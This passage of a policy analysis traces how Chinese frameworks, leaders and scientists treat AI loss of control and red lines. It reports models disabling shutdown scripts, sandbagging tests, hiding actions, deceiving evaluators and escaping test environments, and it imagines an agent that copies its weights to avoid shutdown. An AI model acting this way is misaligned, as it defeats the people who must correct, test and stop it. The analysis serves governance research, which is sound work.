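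They also added a governance principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control", and an appendix that puts human control first among the requirements for trustworthy AI. The appendix recommends a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. Sheehan and Singer report that the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. This technical advice to developers repeats Zhang Jun's idea of a stop button.

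Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explainer of the second version, considered its treatment of extreme risks one of its most important changes. He wrote that it made existential risks a policy consideration, including the possibility that AI develops behaviour nobody can control.

The third version came out on 14 September 2026, and TC260 added two things that bear on control. One is in the preface, where TC260 wrote that AI is already showing a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models and algorithms learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively, with each improvement helping to produce the next. TC260 asked whether the speed and direction of the technology might go beyond what people can anticipate and control, and called for attention and vigilance.

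The other addition concerns what models do now. The drafters list behaviour that departs from expectations among the inherent risks of AI models. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Acquiring outside resources was part of a future scenario in 2024, but two years later a version of it appears near hallucination on a list of model defects.

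A box in the same part of the framework gives examples from industry reports. A few models kept working after users told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable evaluation. Some broke out of isolated test environments and intruded into real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour could defeat safety constraints and human intervention, and that it casts doubt on whether evaluations work.

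These examples fall between malfunction and escape. They are malfunctions because the models exceeded their permissions and, presumably, somebody eventually stopped them. But people would rely on shutdown scripts and honest evaluations to prevent an escape, and a model that disables a shutdown script to finish an ordinary task has shown one of the abilities a more dangerous system would need.

### Where the frameworks' ideas came from

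The signatories in Shanghai and TC260 both moved from making predictions to citing incidents, and the signatories did so about 14 months earlier. The remaining two items on the Beijing list, self-improvement and deception, are both prominent in the 2026 framework. The committee may have adopted the scientists' ideas, but these similarities don't prove it.

The drafters had other sources, however. They attributed the incidents to industry reports, and there was plenty of news in the months before publication. According to The Straits Times, escaped OpenAI agents were behind a July 2026 intrusion that the model-hosting company Hugging Face investigated. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The news alone would have given a regulator enough reason to write about both subjects.

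The closest match in wording comes from Zheng Nanning, a scientist outside the IDAIS group who lectured the Politburo in April 2025. In a keynote speech at the World AI Conference that July, he argued that AI was showing a capacity for self-improvement and that, once it ran its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". The preface of September 2026 expresses the same idea in nearly the same words. Concordia AI found Zheng's remarks notable because he had briefed the Politburo and had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI. He may have influenced the drafters, or they may have read the same discussions of recursive self-improvement that he had, but the phrase is not unusual enough to show which.

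The escape scenario counts as parallel by the tests set out earlier. Scientists described it first and met officials before the first framework appeared, but no citation, distinctive phrase or drafting record connects their joint statements to TC260's text.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Chinese leaders had spoken about human control before 2026 but had not added much detail. The Carnegie Endowment had suggested the July 2025 conference in Shanghai as an early test of how seriously top leaders took frontier safety. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang said that humanity should always control AI, but Concordia AI found that the official summary of his speech was very similar to the previous year's.

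Xi (2026) went further in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, calling AI a "trusted tool for humanity" and asking for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also said that AI was advancing at staggering speed and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January, Xi had raised a similar concern at a Politburo study session, but about future technologies in general.

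Some of the terms Xi used had already appeared in TC260's frameworks. He asked his audience to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI (*neisheng* 内生 and *yansheng* 衍生). TC260 uses both as risk categories, and it added the secondary category in its 2025 framework. TC260's principle of preventing loss of control was also ten months old when Xi spoke. These terms suggest that his speechwriters had read the framework or worked with people who had. Research institutes and companies helped to write the framework, so technical experts probably influenced what Xi said about AI risk, though the evidence doesn't show whether the scientists who signed the IDAIS statements were among them.

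The wording then returned to lower-level documents. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) has the same list of laws, monitoring, warning and response, followed by the same promise of human control. In September, TC260 put that list, almost phrase for phrase, into its own principle on preventing loss of control.

It is less clear which danger Xi meant. Arcesati thinks he was probably referring to AI systems that misbehave, and reads his mention of inherent risks as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves. But she finds no clear evidence that China's leaders worry about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, points to a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power when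 AI is widespread. People could lose this kind of control by leaving too many decisions to AI, even if it always obeyed them.

Xi spoke of AI as a "fine steed" that China would help to gallop with both speed and stability, whereas Zhang Jun had spoken of a runaway horse in 2023.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's forum, attributes the change in tone to the progress of Chinese models. She argues that while Chinese models lagged behind, decision makers saw the safety of foundation models (the large general models that products run on) as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, she argues, leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share those audiences' safety concerns. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or merely opportunistic.

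The table sorts the main texts by the problem that best fits their wording. For some texts, especially Zhang Jun's and Xi's, another problem fits almost as well.

| Text | Best fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Xi at the Politburo, October 2018 | State control | "Controllable" appears with security and reliability; Sheehan reads such early uses as national control |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Escape | The sentence names no cause, but Zeng's explanations do |
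| Zeng Yi at the Security Council, July 2023 | Escape | A superintelligence would have no reason to protect people |
| Zhang Jun at the Security Council, July 2023 | Malfunction | The remedy is a stop button |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Escape | AI competes with humans for control |
| Shanghai statement, July 2025 | Escape | Models deceive people and undermine control |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Escape | A sudden leap in intelligence comes before the bid for power |
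| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Malfunction | He describes no AI with aims of its own |
| Framework 3.0, preface, September 2026 | Escape | AI improves itself faster than people can anticipate |
| Framework 3.0, box on model behaviour, September 2026 | Malfunction | Models exceed their permissions during ordinary tasks and tests |

Other official texts from 2026 also raise concerns short of AI escaping human control. In guidelines on AI agents issued in May, regulators listed "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, treating it as a malfunction. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. That could happen even if the models worked exactly as their users intended, because Beijing could not control those users.

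### How deep the agreement goes

The frameworks are not binding, including their passages about AI escaping human control, but Sheehan and Singer say that China tends to turn guidance into binding standards faster than the United States does. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after the second framework, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

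That record is only partly reassuring. The plan's standards in effect by October 2025 included rules for labelling AI-generated content, and Sheehan and Singer observe that control of politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules. Standards for controlling information, which matter to the state's own control of AI, are further along than any on AI escaping human control. Labelling is also far easier to standardize, because engineers know how to label content but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable model can be shut down.

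The warnings are probably meant mainly for a Chinese audience, although TC260 publishes the frameworks in English as well as Chinese. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the second version was mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers. TC260 launched it during China's cybersecurity week, not at the UN meetings a week later, where the government presented a different initiative. The third version probably has the same main audience, as TC260 released it at the same annual event, according to Xinhua.

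The general principles in TC260's third version make innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). The same sentence gives development and safety equal weight and calls preventing risk the starting point and the goal of governance. These three claims are hard to reconcile. If a promising model looked hard to control, a regulator could cite the sentence either to approve it or to stop it.

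The drafters ask regulators to tolerate new technology and give developers room for mistakes in supervised trials, but also to act promptly against risks to human survival. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng says that the level of protection should rise with the specific risks regulators find, rather than follow a fixed balance. He also says that innovation without safety could become destructive.

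Basing precautions on evidence works for risks that become visible gradually, but less well for a sudden leap of the kind TC260 described in 2025 or for models that hide their abilities from the people measuring the risk. Precautions against those dangers would have to be in place before the evidence appeared.

Some official advisers see the danger as remote. In a November 2025 report, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, ranked risks for governance by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence a medium-to-low priority. According to Concordia AI, CAICT rated the potential harm as very high, but the near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology as low. Data leaks from customer-service chatbots ranked higher, at medium, because they are likely and the technology is already in use. Two CAICT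 employees had signed the Shanghai statement four months earlier.

CAICT ranks an escape low because it considers one unlikely, but its report still calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. A ministry with limited staff may sensibly deal with leaking chatbots first. The method is weak because low likelihood can push even an extreme harm down the list. The problem then gets serious attention only once it has become likely, when there may be little time to solve it. The ranking also predates the incidents of summer 2026. By CAICT's own criteria, models that disable shutdown scripts are a reason to raise at least the likelihood estimate.

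According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo writes that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible.

This confidence has a real basis, because the Chinese state can give orders to data centres, network operators and company executives much more easily than most governments can. Those powers would probably be enough if the problem were a reckless company or a product that broke the rules. But they are powers over people and equipment, so they are more reassuring about a loss of state control than about an AI escaping.

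Officials can stop an AI system by cutting its power only if they know that something is wrong and can reach every copy. They might not know, because models can conceal their actions and underperform in tests, as TC260's examples show. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and TC260 notes that developers can't update or repair every copy of an open model. A blackout in China would not stop a copy on a server in another country or an American model.

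The legal basis for such an order is also uncertain. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of one of the scholars' proposed AI laws, has argued that the State Council should have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. He calls this a "safety valve" and would allow its use only under strict conditions. Zhou based the proposal on leading scientists' warnings about misaligned superintelligence, and he evidently does not think the state's existing powers are enough.

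## Red lines that AI must not cross

The scientists propose a set of red lines to determine when officials should order an AI developer to stop. A red line is a specific AI behaviour or use that must never occur, however useful the system is and however unlikely the harm seems. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the website of a September 2025 appeal known in English as the Global Call for AI Red Lines, defines red lines as prohibitions that hold "under any circumstances".

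A working red line has four parts: a named behaviour, a prohibition on it, a way to detect breaches, and a consequence for them. For example, a drink-driving law sets a blood alcohol limit and forbids driving above it, but it would be little more than advice if police had no breathalysers and offenders kept their licences.

Red lines can prohibit harmful uses of AI by people or harmful behaviour by AI systems acting on their own, such as copying themselves without authorisation or breaking into computers (World Economic Forum, 2025). Speakers in China also use the term (红线, *hongxian*) for fairly ordinary limits on people. In the CCTV interview that 华侨网 reprinted, the interviewer said that the third AI Safety Governance Framework sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Ji reports in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’* that government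 advisers at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan, wanted the government to set red lines because of job losses and threats to data security.

Official texts contain several things that look like red lines but lack some of the four parts. A risk category, such as "model defects", helps developers know what to look for but doesn't forbid anything. A risk grade ranks how serious a danger is, so that regulators can ask for more precautions at higher grades. Even a risk with the top grade may be acceptable if the precautions are good enough, whereas crossing a red line is unacceptable whatever the precautions.

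The phrase most easily confused with a red line is "safety bottom line" (安全底线, *anquan dixian*). In its third framework, TC260 wants regulators to hold this line strictly and to act promptly against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The interests it protects are so broad that a regulator could invoke it against a chatbot that leaks medical records or against a rogue superintelligence. TC260 uses the phrase again in its principle on human control. MIRI quotes the official English translation of Xi's Shanghai speech, which has "strengthen the line of security" at the same point, probably translating the same Chinese phrase.

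Some Chinese scholars want to make the bottom line more exact. Weng Chunlu's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) starts from "bottom-line thinking", which means planning for the worst case, here described metaphorically as an AI "Chernobyl accident". It proposes safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and enough redundancy to tolerate faults. A bottom line with thresholds would be much closer to a red line. But Weng is a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, and the proposal is not Party policy.

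### The Beijing statement of March 2024

The second IDAIS meeting, which the Safe AI Forum held with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, produced the scientists' main list of red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". The signatories recalled that scientists and governments had cooperated during the Cold War to help avert nuclear war. They named five red lines and promised to add more at later meetings.

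The signatories' first red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help. This applies to building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies.

The next red line is power-seeking, which means that no AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the Biological or Chemical Weapons Convention. No system should be able to carry out a cyberattack on its own that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

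The last red line, on deception, protects the other four. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross the others. A ban on self-copying would be of little use if a model could hide that ability during tests.

The statement prohibits the capability itself for replication, cyberattacks and deception, so a model that could hack a bank and steal from it would cross the line even if it never tried. For power-seeking, it prohibits only actions. Other wording is much less precise. Nobody could enforce limits that depend on "unduly", "substantially" or "serious" without first agreeing on what those words mean, and the statement gives no figure for a serious financial loss.

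The statement specifies which behaviours are prohibited, but only outlines a plan for detecting them. The signatories asked for methods of testing the red lines before there is a meaningful risk that a system will cross them. They recommended more red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and automated evaluations under human oversight. They also said developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

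To enforce the red lines, the signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds, so that each government could see the most advanced AI within its borders and restrict dangerous models. They proposed that countries have access to global markets only if an international audit finds that their rules meet a common standard. They also wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, and asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They did not propose a specific penalty for a developer whose model crosses a line.

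On the second day of the meeting, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the model developer 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the hosts' account, records that they also discussed existential risks and focused on the need for international cooperation. The hosts don't name the officials. They report enthusiasm, which is plausible, but it may have been more for cooperation than for prohibitions, since the Chinese government had called for international AI governance in its Global AI Governance Initiative five months earlier.

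### The five behaviours in official texts

All five behaviours have since appeared as risks in TC260's frameworks, though not all in the same version.

| Behaviour | Beijing statement | TC260's frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself | No system should be able to do this without human approval and assistance | A future AI might copy itself (2024, 2025); AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement (2026) |
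| Seeking power | No system should act to increase its power unduly | A future AI might seek power (2024, 2025); models may take permissions and resources without authorisation (2026) |
| Helping to make weapons | No system should help substantially with weapons of mass destruction | Extremists and terrorists may obtain weapons knowledge through AI (2025) |
| Cyberattacks | No system should be able to carry out seriously harmful attacks on its own | Agents may attack outside systems on their own to finish a task (2026) |
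| Deception | No system should be able to mislead designers or regulators consistently | Models may deceive evaluators and hide their abilities (2026) |

The scientists wrote about what AI should never do. TC260 described how AI might behave, but none of its passages in the table forbids the behaviour.

TC260 comes closest to the scientists on cyberattacks. In the third framework, it distinguishes attackers who use AI from AI agents that start an attack themselves. It warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may break the rules, form the intention to attack, and carry out the whole attack without a human attacker. In severe cases, this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. TC260 also says that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks in research and tests. The scientists' red line covers attacks started by an AI agent if the harm is serious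 enough.

TC260 comes closer to giving an order on weapons. The second framework, as Sheehan and Singer report, asks developers to "ensure exclusion" of sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. This instruction is firm, but it covers only training data. TC260 also warned that terrorists might get such knowledge through retrieval, where a model looks up documents while answering a question. A developer could remove all the sensitive data from training and still release a model that finds the same material online. The Beijing statement covers that case because its red line concerns how much the system helps, regardless of where the information came from.

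Prohibitions on AI behaviour are also new for Chinese regulators. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) observes that Chinese rules have mainly dealt with generative AI, model filing, content moderation and data compliance. Existing requirements may also have little effect. State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. CSET, which published a translation, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given that Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

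Like the escape scenario, the five dangers count as parallels between the scientists' statements and official policy. Official policy does not appear to have adopted the scientists' proposal to ban the behaviours outright so far. Xi has accepted one firm limit, agreeing with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but that limit covers how governments use AI rather than the behaviour of AI systems themselves.

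### Risk grades and catastrophic risks

TC260 proposes grading AI risks instead of a ban. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European office that follows Chinese standards, lists the grading principles among the main changes in the 2025 version. Under the third version, which keeps this approach, regulators and companies should grade a risk by the AI's setting, intelligence and scale of use, and then choose measures to match. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV republished by China National Radio, the new version puts more emphasis than its predecessors on grading, on matching measures to grades, and on practicality.

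A language model that suggests recipes to a few hundred people would get a low risk grade. The same model would get a much higher one if it ran the valves in a chemical plant, where a mistake could kill someone. Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 version of the grading system rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and TC260 left regulators in each sector to adapt it. Health and transport officials could therefore grade the same model differently, which makes sense for ordinary accidents because they know their own sectors best.

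Grading works less well for deception and self-copying. These are behaviours of the model itself, and a developer may discover them before the model has any users. Of the three factors, only the level of intelligence would then help much in judging the danger. A model used only inside a laboratory has a tiny scale of use, but it may be the most capable in the country.

A grade based on the computing power used in training would avoid this problem, because it would apply before anyone used the model. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), claims that TC260 has a special tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ operations. But Sheehan and Singer mention no such tier, and the three factors they list for the 2025 version don't include computing power.

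The third framework also has a line that could lead to something firmer. In the general principles, TC260 says that China should "actively study consensus guidelines for responding to catastrophic AI risks" (积极研究应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则). This commits officials only to studying such guidelines. The principles set no deadline and don't specify the guidelines' content, which could be forbidden behaviours, thresholds for emergency action, or general advice.

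It is also unclear whose consensus TC260 means. It probably means an international one, because two of the principles that follow call for a global governance framework with broad consensus and for international agreement on preventing loss of control. The Beijing signatories had called their own text a consensus statement and warned of catastrophic risks, but both terms are too common in AI diplomacy to show that TC260 borrowed from them. Still, this passage is the most natural place for red lines to enter Chinese policy. A Chinese scientist could now bring the Beijing list back to officials as a contribution to a task they have already set themselves.

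### Between a proposal and a rule

Chinese organisations outside government have worked on what the Beijing statement left unfinished. Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, spoke to ministers at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. He cited the statement's five red lines and argued that countries should agree on such limits as a precaution, because nobody knows how fast AI will progress. He also proposed an international network of testers to watch for early warning signs, and responses prepared in advance for models that cross a risk threshold. For example, a government might require more safety research or closer human oversight until the developer shows that the model is safe.

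A numerical threshold makes it possible to test whether a model has crossed a red line. Suppose testers give a model 100 hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. The developer could promise in advance not to release a model that solves more than 60 until certain safeguards work. Both the developer and the testers would then know what counts as a breach, which is unclear from the words "serious financial losses". The number would be somewhat arbitrary but still useful, like the blood alcohol limit for drivers.

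Tse could already cite testers in China. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence ran evaluations, and several academic laboratories were studying whether models could act autonomously or help with dangerous chemistry and biology.

Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory later wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. According to GCSP, it requires developers to test for extreme-risk capabilities before they release a model, though neither organisation can make a company follow it. A developer that adopts the framework accepts something much closer to a red line than a risk grade is, because a test result can delay a release. But because the thresholds are voluntary, a company under pressure from competitors can raise a threshold when its own model approaches it.

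Chinese companies have also made joint promises. IT之家 (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reports that CAICT and its partners, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework of safety commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The framework builds on commitments an industry alliance published in December 2024 and adds material on preventing risks from frontier AI. CAICT said it would work with the signatory companies through disclosure and testing. That would give outsiders some way to notice broken promises, although CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat and would be checking companies it works closely with.

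The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are clear, verifiable and robustly enforced. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi signed it, as did the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the model developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Z.ai's signature is perhaps the most interesting, because the company would have to obey the red lines itself.

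The signatories agreed that red lines should exist but did not agree on what they should be. The organisers offer examples without endorsing any, and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. One example, which they credit to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, is a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another is a ban on systems that can't be shut down immediately if people lose control of them. Leaving the red lines undefined presumably made the call easier to sign, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence of support for any particular ban.

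The organisers include Premier Li Qiang among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails on AI. But in the July 2025 remark that MIRI quotes, Li only asked for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible", which could be voluntary or binding.

In the slides for a talk, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng adds "human redlines" to those for AI and insists that people must not give up meaningful and sufficient control. An engineer who hands an important decision to a machine and stops checking it would seem to cross such a line, even if the machine behaved perfectly.

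### A model that copies itself during a test

Suppose a Chinese company tests an AI agent on a few isolated computers by having it keep a database running for a week. On the third night, the agent reads a message saying that its computer will be switched off in the morning. Without being asked, it copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a second computer and starts the copy there. The engineers find the copy, shut down both machines and lose only a night's data.

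Under the Beijing statement, this is a breach even though the copy was harmless and the engineers caught it, because the agent has shown that it can copy itself without human approval. The company would now have to demonstrate convincingly that the model won't do it again, and could hardly release the model before then. The government could block the release if it had registered the model, as the signatories wanted. The signatories did not say whether the company must delete the model or may retrain it and try again.

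Under TC260's third framework, the company should treat the incident as a known type of defect, because it fits the framework's description of models that depart from expectations and take outside resources without authorisation. The company would then grade the risk, weighing the agent's high capability against its lack of users and its isolated network. TC260 also wants regulators to allow room for mistakes in supervised trials, and this test was such a trial if a regulator was supervising it. The company could probably repair the model, test it again and continue. A regulator who saw a threat to human survival could invoke the safety bottom line and intervene, but another could decide from the same facts that the test had worked as intended.

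The effect of the red lines would depend heavily on whether anyone outside a company found out that its AI had crossed one. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described to CCTV an evaluation system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that regular professional testing of safety guardrails still urgently needed to be set up. Xinhua reported that both institutions helped write the framework.

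The strict rule has the advantage here of not relying on the judgement of engineers or officials. Engineers who have spent months on a model will be inclined to see the copy as a curiosity, and so will an official who wants the company to succeed. But a red line can also backfire, because a company that expects to lose its model after one bad result has more reason to test less thoroughly or keep quiet about what it finds than one that expects help with repairs.

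Another difficulty is that the Beijing ban on AI being *able* to copy itself, read literally, might cover a large share of the agents now in use. Copying files is one of the simplest things a computer does, and any competent coding agent with access to its own weights could probably do it. Engineers could block that access, but the safeguard would then lie in the computer system around the model, and drafters would have to make that explicit in the rule. A more workable version might forbid developers from deploying a model that can spread to machines they don't control. The Global Call's organisers cite expert forecasts from 2024 that give a median date of 2027 for AI that can replicate and spread across the internet on its own.

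A second test after the repair would not prove much under either approach. TC260 itself reports that some models recognise when they are being tested and hide what they have done. If the repaired agent leaves the second computer alone, the engineers may have fixed the fault, or the agent may have learned what the engineers were testing for.

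## Oversight of AI developers inside China

In the Oxford statement of October 2023, the first IDAIS signatories asked each government to oversee the AI developers on its own territory. CHAI published the statement in English and Chinese, and the Chinese version is stricter in one important place.

The signatories recommended "mandatory registration for the creation, sale or use of models" above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. Registration would give governments "critical and currently missing visibility into emerging risks". The signatories didn't set the threshold or make clear how a developer could apply it when creating a model, before anyone has tested the model's capabilities. Officials would have to rely on a forecast, or on a rough substitute such as the size of the training run.

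They also wanted governments to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers. The auditors would examine a model's safety and the company's information security, including its protection against model theft. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments, their risk management policies, and predictions of how their systems would behave in the auditors' tests and after release. The predictions are useful because they show regulators how well developers understand their models. If a company predicts that its model will refuse to help with a cyberattack and the auditors then get it to help, the regulator learns that the model is unsafe and that the company misjudged it.

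The most demanding proposal is that developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross red lines, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. Regulators often have to find a fault before they can take a product off the market, but under this proposal a company could not release its model without convincing evidence. In the Chinese version, developers "must" (必须) prove that their systems will not cross these lines to obtain the regulator's approval (批准), which a Chinese official would probably read as a proposal for licensing.

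Such a licence might be impossible to get. The signatories wrote that making advanced AI safe enough will take "immense research progress", so a strict regulator could find that no developer of the most advanced models has adequate proof of safety. Stuart Russell, one of the conveners, accepted that consequence when the statement came out, saying that developers who can't demonstrate safety can't build or deploy their systems.

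The Beijing signatories repeated the demand for registration in March 2024. In Venice that September, the signatories proposed that developers demonstrate their models' safety to a domestic authority. The Chinese government can accept a domestic authority much more easily than foreign inspectors, because Chinese regulators would judge Chinese companies.

### The Third Plenum's clause on AI safety

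At its Third Plenum in July 2024, between the Beijing and Venice meetings, the Party's Central Committee promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation of its decision (2024). Sheehan suggests a more literal version, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The Committee didn't specify who would run the system, which developers it would cover or what they would have to do.

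The clause is in the decision's chapter on national security. It comes at the end of item 51, on public security governance, after disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biological risks. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, finds three other mentions of AI among the decision's 300 reform measures, which are due by 2029. They cover AI as a strategic industry, international cooperation on AI, and, in the section on cyberspace and public opinion, the Party's aim to improve how generative AI is developed and managed.

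Sheehan bases his reading largely on this placement. Since the Committee dealt with generative AI and public opinion elsewhere, he is confident that the safety clause doesn't refer to what chatbots say. He thinks the Committee had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. Bit Wise quotes him calling the clause the clearest indication yet that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership.

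The neighbouring clauses also support a less dramatic reading, that the Committee was asking for protection against hackers and data leaks. The same sentence begins with a promise to strengthen cybersecurity, and the Chinese text uses *anquan* in both halves. The official translators chose "security" for networks and "safety" for AI, while BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenums Resolution on Reforms* (2024) refers to an "AI security supervision system". Regulators had also built their existing AI evaluations around content, and could meet the new instruction just by extending them.

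The Party's study material didn't settle the question. One guide to the decision is a book of a hundred questions and answers, which publishers under the Party's propaganda and organisation departments compiled to help people understand and carry out the decision, according to CSIS's *党的二十届三中全会《决定》学习辅导百问*. Sheehan reports that an official explainer accompanying the decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the frontier risks that Western researchers discuss. The later *People's Daily* op-ed was closer to the scientists' position. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for large general-purpose models that are safe and controllable.

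Some Chinese economists see AI oversight as a way to promote growth. In *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, Zhang and Li (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), call the oversight system an inevitable response to AI's risks and a first step towards removing institutional constraints and generating new economic growth. They want the state to lead, with markets and professional communities also playing a part. Their article opened a journal section on studying the plenum.

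Sheehan's argument gives good reason to doubt that the clause is about censorship, but weaker reason to think the leaders feared losing control of AI, because a cyberattack on a power grid is also a large-scale threat to public safety. The clause came nine months after the Oxford statement and four months after the Beijing signatories met senior officials, but it contains none of the scientists' distinctive proposals, such as a capability threshold or independent audits, so it counts as parallel.

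### Rules since the plenum

Sheehan suggested watching whether China gave more power to institutions focused on frontier safety, and whether it wrote their tests into regulations. The first change in national law, a revision of the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, did neither. It added an Article 20 on AI, in which the state promises to support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. The article is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which describes what the state will do. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, it creates no new binding duties for developers.

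The Party's priorities for the next five years were no more specific about oversight. CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee* translates the October 2025 document on which the legislature was to base the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)* shows that the document's passage on AI comes under the heading "Digital China" and starts with faster innovation, breakthroughs in core technologies and the supply of computing power. The bilingual edition of *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* still has a chapter on public safety governance in its part on national security, the same arrangement as in the plenum decision.

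In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued ethics rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they go ahead. Concordia AI notes that the draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", an exception that the final rules leave out. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts.

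These reviews come closer to the Oxford statement than anything in the Cybersecurity Law, because they take place before a project starts. But the first reviewers are the developer's own committee or a service centre that the developer hires. The scientists wanted a company to convince the regulator, but under the ethics measures it may have to convince only its own committee. Much will depend on the supporting standards that CAICT and a national standards institute plan to write. CAICT is also considering opening a review centre.

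In May 2026 the CAC and other regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to discover, interrupt and block improper behaviour by an agent, and to recover from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. For instance, an agent that orders supplies for a factory may choose a seller, but the manager should be able to overrule it. These precautions are useful for a product already in use, but they don't require a developer to tell the government about a new model or to prove that it is safe.

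Chinese standards allow but do not require developers to commission third-party safety assessments, and they envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing open models. A developer can therefore choose a lenient assessor or skip the assessment. Mandatory independent audits of frontier developers are still an unofficial proposal in China.

The state has meanwhile built expertise that an oversight system would need. In February 2026, CAICT added frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, to its safety benchmark. AI Safety in China reports that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, so outsiders couldn't tell which companies had done badly.

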